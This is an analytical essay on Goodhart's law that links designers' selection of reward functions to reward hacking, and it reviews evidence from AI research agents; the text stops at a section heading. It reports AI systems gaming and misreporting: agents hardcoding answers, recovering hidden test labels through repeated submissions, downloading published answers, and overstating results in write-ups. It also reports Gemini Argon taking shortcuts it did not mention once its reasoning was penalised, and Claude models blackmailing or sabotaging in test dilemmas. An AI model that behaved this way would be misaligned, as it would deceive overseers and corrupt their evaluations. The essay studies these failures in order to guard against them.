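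The judge can also be wrong about outcomes that a video should show. The BIRD researchers found that their vision-language model had scored clips in which the camera angle hid the result. People noticed the problem, and the researchers rendered the clips again. The model's ratings also differed from the benchmark by about 0.42 on high-scoring policies, compared with about 0.23 for human raters. If the benchmark is roughly right for those policies, the judge is least reliable late in a search, when it has to choose between good candidates.

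Naturalness poses a different problem, because people can see the movement and still disagree about it. On the 17 clips that both raters judged for naturalness, their ratings had a correlation of only 0.54, and with so few clips the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Even when the raters unknowingly rated 16 clips a second time, the correlation with their own first ratings was only 0.71. A search guided by one of these raters would partly fit that person's taste.

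Replacing the score with human judgement also makes luck a bigger problem again. A simulator can run thousands of test episodes, but the two raters produced only 300 usable annotations across 22 tasks, or about 14 per task. A designer who used so few ratings to choose between dozens of reward functions could easily pick one that the raters happened to like that day.

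## Is a designer's mistake the same as a machine exploiting its objective?

Reward hacking is the usual name for what happens when a learning agent earns reward in a way that its designers did not intend, as when a robot collects a walking reward by hopping. A designer who keeps the highest-scoring of ten designs is also pursuing a number that stands in for a goal. The two processes match part by part:

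| | Trial-and-error design | Training |
|---|---|---|
| What the search changes | The design, such as a reward function | The model's parameters, the numbers inside it |
| One step of the search | A trial | A training step, which adjusts the parameters slightly |
| What guides the search | The score | The training objective, such as the return |
| What people really want | The goal | The intended behaviour |

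The two processes differ most in their steps. In each trial, the designer gets a few numbers after a whole training run and has to guess what to change next, whereas a training step usually computes how to adjust every parameter at once.

The agent's search takes place inside the designer's, so a flaw in the score leads the designer to choose the wrong reward function, and a flaw in the reward function leads the agent to the wrong behaviour.

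### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) builds on an earlier discussion by Garrabrant and sorts the failures of proxies into four types. In its simplest setting, someone keeps only the options whose measure M is above a threshold, hoping that these options also do well on the goal G.

In a regressional failure, M equals G plus noise, so options with a high M tend to have both a high G and a lot of favourable noise. The lucky seed is an example from design. An example from machine learning involves a reward model, which predicts which of two answers people will prefer. If a program generates many answers and returns the one with the highest score from the reward model, that score is probably too high.

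*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives an answer's expected true quality from its predicted score. If quality and the reward model's error are both normally distributed and the error averages zero, the result is the same shrinkage formula that applies to a designer's trials. Regressional failure explains the part of the gap between score and goal that is due to luck. It also explains some of the other two parts if a score's blind spots or a design's fit to the trial conditions vary from design to design independently of quality.

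An extremal failure occurs when M and G are correlated among ordinary options but not among extreme ones. For example, among clumsy early designs for lifting a cube, those with more successful lifts probably have better control. Late in the search, the designer may be able to gain the last few successful lifts only with designs that drive the motors too hard.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained AI agents to fly a plane in the Atari game Riverraid, rewarding them for staying alive and shooting as little as possible. Agents that flew skilfully survived for longer and scored game points by passing checkpoints. But some agents exploited a bug that halted the plane at the start of the level, and collected the reward without going anywhere. Extremal failure mostly explains the part of the gap that comes from a measure that doesn't capture the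 goal. It can also explain poor performance in new conditions, if the search selects designs that depend on an oddity of the simulator.

In a causal failure, someone raises M by a route that does not affect G. A designer who doubles every reward, for example, doubles the returns without making the arm lift the cube more often. Gao and colleagues suggest a similar case for machines. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to score long answers highly. Training can then make answers longer without making them more informative.

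In a causal failure, the measure also misses the goal, but Manheim and Garrabrant point out that it requires an intervention. A designer can cause one by editing a design to raise its score, but not by writing ten designs in advance and picking one.

An adversarial failure involves another party with its own aims, either a second person or a capable AI system. A reward function doesn't qualify because it has no aims. For example, reviewers who favour papers with high scores give authors a reason to search for the best seed. That search adds to the luck part, but an adversary can enlarge any of the three parts.

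Gao and colleagues did not expect their models to be capable of adversarial strategies, and warned that their results might not hold for models that were. More recent models are more capable. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi reviews Google's safety report on its Argon model and concludes that Argon can often defeat monitoring of its written reasoning when it has a motive, although this hurts its performance on hard tasks.

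### Why optimising a proxy can help and then hurt

If normally distributed noise were the only problem, a higher score would always mean higher expected quality. In many experiments, however, the true objective improves at first and then gets worse as the score rises.

Suppose a cleaning robot works for at most an hour a day. Its owner values an hour of mopping at 2 and an hour of dusting at 1, but the reward function swaps these values. The robot does neither when training begins. The reward rises fastest if the robot adds two minutes of dusting for every minute of mopping, and the owner benefits from both.

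The hour is full once the robot mops for 20 minutes and dusts for 40. After that, the reward can rise only if dusting replaces mopping, and training ends with a full hour of dusting. This last stage raises the reward from 1.67 to 2 but lowers the value to the owner from 1.33 to 1.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a general version of this account. It describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting less. The expected return is the sum of these frequencies weighted by their rewards, so every reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of possible frequencies. The frequencies that policies can achieve form a solid with flat faces.

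Training moves roughly in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face, then moves along that face. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the first stretch improves both. Moving along the face may then reduce the true reward, which is less likely when the angle is small and more likely the longer training continues.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this on grids and other small artificial problems, using proxies that differed from the true reward by varying amounts. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That percentage depends on the randomly generated reward functions, so it doesn't show how often this happens with rewards that people write. Karwowski and colleagues also derived a rule for stopping optimisation early, given a limit on the angle. The rule prevented every fall, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the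 reward, depending on the environment.

The decline can also be sudden. Pan and colleagues wrote nine flawed proxies for four environments and trained agents of different sizes. Five of the proxies led to low true reward, and with four of these the agents' behaviour changed abruptly above a certain model size.

In one environment, the agent controlled some of the cars joining a motorway. The goal was to keep the average commute short, but the proxy was average speed. Smaller models let the cars merge, which slowed the traffic a little. Larger models stopped the cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the motorway went faster, but the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

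The researchers chose proxies they knew were flawed, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often ordinary rewards fail. But the thresholds are a warning to designers who choose a reward function using a small model and then train a large one with it. All the tests on the small model could look sound without showing how the large model will behave.

### Experiments with reward models

Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall in language models. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's comparisons of pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy and checked them with the gold model.

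They used best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, and reinforcement learning with the proxy's score as the reward. They measured how far each method had moved the language model's answers using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, in nats. This is the average, over the new answers, of the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the method made each answer.

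If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score fitted these formulas:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. In both formulas, α drives the early gain and β the later decline. The best place to stop is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, this is halfway, in units of d, to the point where the whole gain is gone, and for reinforcement learning it is about 37% of the way there. The researchers proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

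Larger proxies and more comparisons produced better results and less decline. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal failure, because optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from. The problem can also appear without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences.

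More recent work explains how the amount of data limits the gain. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, consider answers whose true qualities are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. They prove that the average gain from optimisation can't exceed

σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the original model can't raise the limit. Ten times as many comparisons raise the useful K by only about 2.3 nats.

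The researchers tested the predicted pattern using a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. A curve of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. They conclude that reward optimisation resembles the simple task of picking from a series of random normal draws using noisy comparisons. A designer choosing between noisy trials faces much the same task. Aouad and colleagues also trace the dependence on √K to earlier work on selection bias in data analysis.

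### When the error has a long tail

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat a measure as the goal plus an independent error. They show that the result of optimising the measure depends on how rare large errors are. When errors follow a bell curve, for example, very large ones are extremely rare.

Suppose the goal is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, so its average is 0.5. The table shows the expected value of the goal for an option with a given measured score, for each of three error distributions.

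| Measured score | Normal error, standard deviation 1 | Exponential error, average 1 | Power-law error, at least 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

With a score of 10, the error must be between 9 and 10. Under a bell curve, an error of 9 is over 13,000 times as likely as an error of 10, so the goal is probably close to 1. Under the exponential distribution, an error of 9 is 2.7 times as likely as one of 10. The same ratio applies to errors of 99 and 100, so a higher score gives no further information about the goal.

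Under the power law in the table, an error's probability density falls with the fourth power of its size. Errors of 99 and 100 are then almost equally likely, so an option that scores 100 is expected to be no better than average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the exponential result a weak Goodhart's law, because further optimisation is useless, and the power-law result a strong one, because further optimisation does harm.

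Even mild selection can cause harm. By their rule of thumb for errors with long tails, a measure with a correlation of 0.9 to the goal is safe only for picking about the top half of the options. Picking the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. They also show that if the size of the tail depends on the goal, the expected value of the goal can fall without limit.

The design with the highest score is usually the best choice when the noise in the scores is roughly normal. But if a few training runs produce extremely high scores for reasons unrelated to the design's quality, a very high score can be weaker evidence of a good design than a moderately high one. The same applies to a reward model that is accurate on most answers but makes very large errors on a few.

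### How strongly each process selects

The KL divergence also gives a way to compare a designer's search with a machine's. Describe each design by u, the fraction of possible designs that it outscores. For a design picked at random, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n independent designs, its probability density is nuⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of ln(nuⁿ⁻¹) for the winning design, and since ln u then averages −1/n, it equals

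ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Gao and colleagues also use this formula for best-of-n answers. It gives about 1.4 nats for ten trials and 5.6 for 700, so 70 times as many trials produce only four times the divergence. The limit from Aouad and colleagues is a gain of 1.7σ at 1.4 nats, and the best of ten normal draws comes close to that, averaging 1.54σ. At 5.6 nats, the limit is 3.3σ.

Designers who learn between trials can go further, because each round starts from the last winner. Eureka tries 80 candidates in one search, in five rounds of 16. Choosing the best of 80 independent draws would give 3.4 nats. Choosing the best of 16 in one round gives 1.8 nats, and doing so in all five can give up to 9.2 nats, compared with a search that revises a random candidate in each round. That total is an upper limit because a revision may lose what made the previous winner good.

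Training can go much further because each step begins where the last one ended. Gao and colleagues found that the KL divergence in reinforcement learning grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. With best-of-n, it grows only with the logarithm of n. Reaching a divergence of 20 nats with best-of-n would take about 1.3 billion draws.

However, a nat doesn't produce the same improvement in every process. Gao and colleagues warn against using the KL divergence to compare methods, because reinforcement learning increases it far more than best-of-n does for the same gain. Some changes to a model increase the divergence without affecting the reward. When they compared the methods by proxy score instead, the results looked much more alike. The figures also measure changes in different things, since a designer selects reward functions and training changes a model's answers or actions.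 They support the claim that training can search much further than a person with ten trials, but not the claim that it does a specific multiple of the harm.

### Two cases from language models

In recent work on language models, a designer's choice and a machine's training have produced misleading scores together.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to stop Anthropic's Claude models from misbehaving in tests built around fictional dilemmas, where they sometimes blackmailed an engineer, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests on average. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar dilemmas reduced the rate to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data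 it fell to about 1%.

Training on these test-like dilemmas almost eliminated the fault on the test but did not reduce misbehaviour on a separate set of automated audits. The researchers warn that such training makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much less common. They then tried examples in which a user faces a dilemma and the assistant gives advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these examples lowered the rate of misbehaviour on the test as much as 85 million tokens of the test-like dilemmas had, and the model also did better on the audits.

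The narrow training is mostly an example of fitting a model to the conditions of the trial. The score was accurate for dilemmas like those in the test, but it no longer represented the model's behaviour elsewhere. Manheim and Garrabrant give a similar example of a causal failure, in which a teacher trains pupils in test-taking skills, which weakens the correlation between two tests. The Claude result can be explained without assuming that the model recognised the test or tried to deceive anyone.

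The other case comes from Google. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Before the accident, the model's written reasoning was useful evidence of what it was doing. Under the penalty, training could reduce the visible problem either by making the model take fewer shortcuts or by making it discuss them less. Anyone who counted only the openly discussed shortcuts would have thought the penalty was working well. This was a causal failure, because the measure improved partly in a way that bypassed the goal. Training exploited a mistake that people had made.

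Google uses the result to explain why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. According to its safety report, as quoted by thezvi, the company also avoids using its monitors' output as a training signal, but it does use what the monitors find to fix faults in its training environments. thezvi thinks this indirect pressure has so far been too weak to do meaningful damage to monitoring, but that monitoring is getting harder for other reasons.

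### Where the comparison breaks down

The main argument for treating a designer's mistake and reward hacking as the same failure is mathematical. The same shrinkage formula applies to a lucky trial and an overrated answer, and the same divergence formula applies to the best of ten designs and the best of ten answers. Gao and colleagues go further and suggest that overfitting is a special case of Goodhart's law, with the score on a limited set of examples as the proxy.

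One objection is that repeating a trial removes the effect of luck but not a flaw in the measure. A robot that has learned to hop to earn a reward meant for walking will hop again in the next test and get the same high score. A designer who confuses reward hacking with bad luck will therefore waste time repeating trials when the score is flawed, or may rewrite a good score when the trial was merely unlucky.

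This objection separates luck from the other failures, but not designers from machines. A reward function that fits one learner will keep doing well with that learner, and a designer's flawed task metric will be just as flawed on the next run. Machines can also benefit from errors that a repeat would remove, such as when an agent gets a high return from one lucky episode. Training usually averages over so many episodes that such luck matters less than it does to a designer with ten trials.

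A stronger objection is that a designer can notice a fault in the score and change it, whereas training responds only to its objective, even when the fault would be obvious to a person. Some of the practitioners in Booth and colleagues' survey had intervened to close a loophole.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning gives a rough idea of how much this can help. Suppose the designers collect new human judgements and retrain the reward model k times, at equal distances along the way. If the constants stay the same and the distances simply add up, the final gold score rises by

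βd ln k.

With ten rounds, the increase is about 2.3βd. It comes from reducing the decline that Gao and colleagues attribute to extremal failure. Regressional failure remains, because each new reward model has its own errors. The calculation also assumes that the new judgements are sound. Designers can correct only the faults they notice, and in Google's case the penalty made the shortcuts harder to notice.

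A designer's mistake can still do harm even though the designer's search is weaker than the machine's, because the designer's choice becomes the machine's objective. Picking one of ten reward functions by a flawed score applies only about 1.4 nats of selection, but the training run that follows can optimise the chosen function much further. On the simulated motorway, replacing commute time with average speed seemed a small change, and it caused no visible problem with smaller models, but larger models kept cars from leaving the ramp.

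## Does the problem grow when AI agents run the trials?

A designer can now hand the whole trial-and-error loop to a coding agent, a language model that edits the code, starts a training run, reads the score and decides what to try next. In the systems that write reward functions, the language model does one step of a fixed procedure, but a coding agent can change almost anything, sometimes including how it measures success. It can also run hundreds of trials while nobody watches.

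The number of trials matters less than one might expect, because the best of 1,000 equally good designs scores only about 0.7σ higher on average than the best of 100. The larger risks are that each trial builds on the last winner, and that an agent may raise the score in ways a person would reject or never think of.

### Keeping every change that raises the score

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a program that lets an agent improve the training script of a small language model. The agent edits the script, trains a model for exactly five minutes and reads the score (Garry's List, *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*). The score is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of validation text, so lower is better. The agent keeps a change only if it strictly improves the validation score, and otherwise undoes it (Zou, Lam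 and colleagues, 2026, *FML-bench*).

This rule lets some useless changes through. Suppose that none of the agent's changes makes any difference and the scores vary only by chance. At five minutes each, the agent can try 96 changes in eight hours. The first has a one-in-two chance of beating the original score, the second has a one-in-three chance of beating both earlier scores, and so on. The expected number of kept changes is

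1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/97 ≈ 4.2.

A week of such work would bring the total to only about seven. Four improvements in a night are therefore consistent with no progress, but 20 are not.

The rule also throws away good changes. After 96 useless ones, the best score is about 2.5σ better than the script's true average. A change that improves that average by σ has only about a 7% chance of beating the best score and being kept.

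A search built on five-minute runs may also favour changes that help only in short runs. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) tested agents in a similar setup. They had four hours to improve a training algorithm while watching a proxy measure. The benchmark then ran their version from scratch for up to 12 hours and scored it with a different, hidden measure. The original algorithm scores 0.1 and the best possible result scores 1. The 290 results averaged 0.166, and 43% were below 0.1, meaning the agent would have done better to leave the algorithm unchanged. Forfeited attempts score zero, so if the 43% includes them, fewer of the submitted changes did harm.

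*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who have scaled up autoresearch identify the danger to the validation score as its main weakness. Zou and colleagues provide some evidence of how large that danger is. They ran autoresearch and five other agents on 18 machine learning tasks, with three runs of 100 steps for each task. All six agents used the same language model and saw only validation scores. At the end of each run, the benchmark tested the version with the best validation score once on hidden data.

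The agents' average gains on the hidden data ranged from 0.13 to 0.19, on a scale where 1 is the distance between the worst and best possible scores. The average difference between the validation gain and the hidden gain ranged from 0.025 to 0.045. For autoresearch, the gain was 0.192 and the difference 0.033. These differences are absolute values, so a validation score that was too low counts the same as one that was too high. Chance alone would also produce some difference. The averages put a rough limit on the average overstatement, but we can't tell from them how much of it came from reusing the validation data.

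The timing of autoresearch's improvements suggests that they were not due to luck alone. On average, it reached its best validation score at step 91. If the changes had made no difference, the best score would have been equally likely at any step, and the average would have been about 50. Zou and colleagues report a similar average, 49, for an agent that lists its ideas at the start and tries each one separately.

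### Long searches with an unreliable score

The best-known evidence that research agents overfit comes from MLE-bench, which tests agents on past Kaggle competitions. In an experiment cited in *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), Toledo and colleagues (2025) let agents search as usual, then chose the final submission by either validation score or test score. Choosing by test score raised the share of runs that earned a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points.

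That gain is an upper limit on what better selection could achieve. Picking the highest of many test scores favours solutions that happened to do well on that test data, and a medal won that way might not be repeated on new data. Still, nine points is a lot to lose when the agent has already found the better solution and only has to select it.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues built an agent system called AIRA2 to find out what causes the loss. Eight agents work in parallel, each with its own graphics processor. A central program stores every solution and its score, picks an earlier solution for an agent to revise, and adds the result to the store. It ranks the N solutions from best to worst and picks the one with rank r with a probability proportional to

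(N − r + 1)⁵.

With 100 solutions in the store, the top half gets over 98% of the picks. A solution with a falsely high score will therefore soon have many descendants.

To make the scores more reliable, the researchers used what they call hidden consistent evaluation:

1. Before the search starts, the researchers split the labelled data once at random. The agents train on 80%, the search uses 10% for scoring, and the last 10% is set aside for the final choice.
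2. The agents see the labels of the training part only. They hand in code, and the central program scores it in a separate container and returns just the number.
3. The search picks solutions to revise by their scores on the search part.
4. When time runs out, the program chooses the final submission by its score on the last part, which has played no role in the search.

For comparison, the researchers ran a version in which the agents split the data themselves and reported their own scores, as in earlier systems. The table shows the average percentile rank on 30 competitions. A rank of 76 means roughly that the submission would have beaten 76% of the human entries. The standard errors are between 3.4 and 4.3 points.

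| | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| With hidden consistent evaluation | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Without it | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Difference | 16.5 | 15.0 | 19.7 |

The protocol clearly helped, even though it took a fifth of the data away from training. The version without it stopped improving, but the figures are weak evidence that long searches make agents worse. The fall from 56.8 to 56.3 is much smaller than the standard errors, and over the same two days the share of runs that earned a medal rose from 46.5% to 47.5%.

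Most of the difference also appeared early. The gap was already 16.5 points after three hours, and both versions improved by about the same amount between three and 24 hours. If slow overfitting to reused data had been the main problem, the gap should have started small and grown.

### Noise or memorised data?

Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy, inconsistent evaluation caused the trouble in earlier systems, and that the agents had not memorised the validation data. Their best evidence comes from comparing two ways of making the final choice within the protocol. Using the search part, which the agents had been trying to do well on for 72 hours, would have given results nearly as good as using the untouched part, and those results kept improving throughout. This agrees with the third view of trial-and-error design.

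When every agent draws its own test split, a mediocre solution can win by drawing easy examples. Using the same split for all agents makes their scores easier to compare. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time, and on 10% of examples one is right and the other wrong. If each is tested on its own random 1,000 examples, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points. If both are tested on the same 1,000, the standard deviation falls to 1.0 point, because a hard set of examples lowers both scores together.

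The experiment does not fully separate noise from other explanations, though, because the protocol changes several things at once. It fixes the split, hides the labels, takes scoring away from the agents and separates the final choice from the search. An agent that reports its own score can get a high number from a lucky split, from validation examples leaking into training, or from measuring the wrong thing. To isolate the effect of noise, researchers would have to hide the labels but draw a new split for every solution, or fix the split and leave the labels visible.

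The word "noise" also covers two different faults here. One is a lucky split, which a second test would expose. The other is a bug in an agent's evaluation code, and Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe bugs that gave perfect scores on any split. One such bug ended all further progress in the search where it occurred, since nothing can beat a perfect score. These bugs produce the long-tailed error that El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn about.

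It is still worth letting agents build on earlier winners. In another version of AIRA2, the agents started every attempt from scratch and the program picked the best. That version had the reliable scores but reached only 65.2 after 72 hours, compared with 76.0 for the full system. Hambardzumyan and colleagues add that real overfitting may still appear when agents have more computing power.

### When the agent can see the answers

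Askarbekuly and colleagues tested what agents do when they can access the answers. The researchers needed a program for an app that checks people's memorisation of the Quran. Given an error-filled transcript from speech recognition, the program had to identify the verses recited and split the transcript by verse, or reject the recording if it was not a recitation. The score was the sum of three error rates, so 0 was perfect, and a program that rejected everything scored 2.

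The researchers gave the task to two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each agent had three runs, with the same instructions and a limit of 30 experiments or one hour. In the first study, the agents were scored on the same 258 recordings they were working with, and a report on each failure printed the correct verses.

All six runs arrived at the same general method. Claude Code stopped after 12 or 13 experiments and wrote no answers into its code. Codex ran up to 30, and its final programs contained 19 to 41 verse numbers. A few of these could be legitimate constants, but one program had an entry that matched a single garbled transcript to its answer. Two of the three Codex runs scored higher than the official answers would have, because two of the labels were inconsistent.

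Before the second study, the researchers wrote down their predictions that Codex's score would fall much more than Claude Code's on new recordings, that the gap between the two would narrow or reverse, and that both agents' programs would still be far better than the starting program. They then let the agents work with 151 recordings and tested the final programs on the other 107. They also removed the answers from the failure reports, told both agents about the hidden test, and isolated each run from the others.

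| Average error score (lower is better) | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| First study, visible recordings | 0.078 | 0.007 |
| Second study, 151 training recordings | 0.069 | 0.020 |
| Second study, 107 held-out recordings | 0.121 | 0.251 |
| The same, leaving out errors in rejecting recordings | 0.121 | 0.085 |

Codex no longer wrote any answers into its code. Askarbekuly and colleagues count their first prediction as confirmed because the average gap between training and held-out scores was 0.231 for Codex and 0.052 for Claude Code. But the held-out set contained only two recordings that were not recitations, and one Codex program accepted one of them, which by itself added 0.5 to its score. Without the rejection errors, the average gap is about 0.065 for Codex and still 0.052 for Claude Code, which is hardly a difference with three runs each.

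Codex also did better on the new recordings in the main part of the task, although the researchers had expected its solutions to transfer badly. The extra experiments that drove its training score towards zero were mostly wasted but did no harm. Other people ran two more agents on the same task, and the results fit this pattern. The agent that stopped earliest, after five to nine experiments, did worst on the held-out recordings.

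The study therefore supports only the claim that the same agent wrote answers into its code in all three runs when it could see them, and in none when it could not. Four things changed between the two studies, so it is unclear which mattered most. The hidden answers and the new recordings probably mattered more than the warning, because they made memorising useless.

### Lucky seeds and leaked labels

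Agents can also exploit a score without seeing any answers. Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, lists several ways, including privately running a method with many seeds and sharing only the best result. The example comes from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, where Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe it slightly differently. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many seeds, used the one with the best score to train the next generation, and repeated the cycle. They don't say that it hid the other seeds.

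Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 searched for ways to train a strong language model using only labels from a weaker one. Each method's score was the fraction of the performance gap it closed between the weak model and a properly trained strong model. Two researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of agent time at a cost of about $18,000.

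The agents had no labels for the test data, but they could submit predictions for scoring without limit. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned the test set into a validation set. The agent that picked seeds trained each generation from the best model, so it could pass on the benefit of a lucky training run. Anyone who uses its method with a new seed will lose that benefit.

Some agents also used the scores to recover the labels. They changed one test answer, kept the rest the same and checked whether the score went up. They did this for the five examples they were least sure of. Five labels hardly affect the result on a large test, but with unlimited submissions the same method would reveal every label. Limiting submissions stopped such behaviour only when the limit was about ten in hundreds of hours. Under looser limits, the agents did the same things but used their submissions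 more carefully.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. They responded by trying two of the agents' methods on new kinds of data. The best one worked on both mathematics and programming problems, and the other worked only on mathematics. They also took a method that had scored 0.78 and tried it on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It gained half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they had not adapted the method well enough, but they note that the agents tend to find ideas that exploit features of the particular data and models they work with.

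A hundred trials by agents may also be less varied than a hundred by different people. When Wen and colleagues gave the nine agents no directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that its agents used the same published technique in 98% of the methods they proposed for reducing sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users.

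Luck accounts for a larger share of the winner's lead when the designs differ less in true quality. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, giving each agent a different starting direction kept the ideas varied, and the agents also reached higher scores sooner.

### What agents say about their results

People usually read an agent's summary before its logs, and the summary can be the least reliable part. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method.

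A designer who relied on those write-ups would have made the same mistake as one who trusts a lucky score. A lucky score misleads by accident, but a write-up can omit the failed attempts that would have shown the score was lucky.

Something similar happened when agents wrote whole research papers. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment in which agents spent six days on the main questions of two unpublished papers. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, one reviewer wrote, "The results seem clearly a result of post hoc choices".

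The agents had several automated reviewers to check their drafts. They gave too much weight to the most lenient one, which had recommended acceptance early, and cited it in their final reports. The agents again favoured the highest score, this time among reviewers instead of seeds. However, the human reviewers knew the papers came from AI and might have preferred their own approach to the question.

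Other agents have dealt with noise better than many people do. The AI company Prime Intellect had agents search for faster recipes for training a model, and gave them a slightly high estimate of the noise between training runs. In 62 of about 100 agent runs, the agents measured the noise themselves, and these runs were especially common among the best results. In 42, they also discovered that repeating a recipe with the same seed changes the result a little, because graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order. This noise is much smaller than the noise between seeds, so an agent that compares two recipes on a shared seed can detect smaller differences with the same amount of computing.

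The stronger models may have been better at both checking noise and finding recipes, so measuring the noise may not have caused their success. Even so, these agents checked it without being told to.

### Controls that do not work on people

A designer who has seen which test examples a model gets wrong can't forget them, and seldom records every idea that failed. Agents can work under stricter conditions. The agents in AIRA2 never saw the labels used for scoring. A new copy of an agent can start with no memory of earlier trials, which allowed Bertran and colleagues to test whether a short description was enough to rebuild a design. The agents used by Askarbekuly and colleagues saved every experiment as a separate version of the code, so anyone can count the trials behind the winning score.

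That count is valuable because usually nobody knows how many other scores the designer discarded before reporting one. If the log includes repeated trials, it also provides the figures for the shrinkage formula. Wen and colleagues kept such logs outside the agents' reach, and point out that the logs include the dead ends that researchers rarely publish.

The agents found several gaps in the controls. One Codex run in the recitation study used a shared version-control database to read the logs of earlier runs and another agent's unfinished solution. Claude Code twice saved notes for future runs in its long-term memory, but these had no effect because the researchers never reused the folders the notes applied to. Nobody had forbidden either action. The researchers discarded the affected runs and gave each new run a fresh copy of the code with no history and no test data.

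Resetting an agent also doesn't erase what its language model learned before the experiment. Winning solutions to many Kaggle competitions are public, and Hambardzumyan and colleagues can't tell how much of AIRA2's improvement came from recalling them. A longer search might give the agent more chances to recall a winning solution.

Logs help only if somebody reads them. The researchers who ran the paper-writing experiment spent over a hundred hours on their agents' logs. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes a run in which the score rose in steady steps and the person in charge at first reported that all the agents had done valuable work. A closer look at individual agents showed, among other things, that one had abandoned its own run to copy a competitor.

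AIRA2 itself provides the clearest example of a gap. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also ran it on 20 research tasks outside Kaggle, where it beat the best published result on 11. They then read all the code and found problems with five of those 11 results. On a test of questions about financial reports, the agent downloaded the original dataset, matched the test questions to their published answers and scored a perfect 1.0, compared with 0.78 for the best published method. Hiding the labels in the experiment made no difference because anyone could download them.

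## Which checks and design methods catch the failure?

The robot arm scored 0.90 in its trial but made acceptable lifts only half the time. Luck, the conditions of the trial and a measure that missed the goal all contributed to the gap, and each needs a different check.

| Check | What it exposes | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| Run the winner again with fresh seeds | Luck | A design that suits only the trial's learner or room; a score that counts the wrong thing |
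| Run the leading designs with other algorithms, settings and environments | Fit to the conditions of the trial | A score that is wrong everywhere; conditions that nobody thought to try |
| Ask someone who played no part in the choice to judge the behaviour, or read a measure that the search did not use | A measure that misses the goal | Rare faults; faults that neither the judge nor the measure picks up |

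The second check has to include some of the rejected designs. If only the winner runs under new conditions and its score falls, the conditions may be harder for every design. The winner was overfit if a design it beat in the trial now beats it.

The third check usually covers the fewest cases, because people are slow. A judge who watches 20 lifts and sees no violent ones can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 14% of lifts are violent. The judgement also stops being independent once the designer revises the design to please the judge. Keeping separate data for the final choice, or revealing a score only when it improves, as the Ladder does, limits overfitting to the test cases, but the hidden cases are still scored with the same measure.

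### What repeats cost

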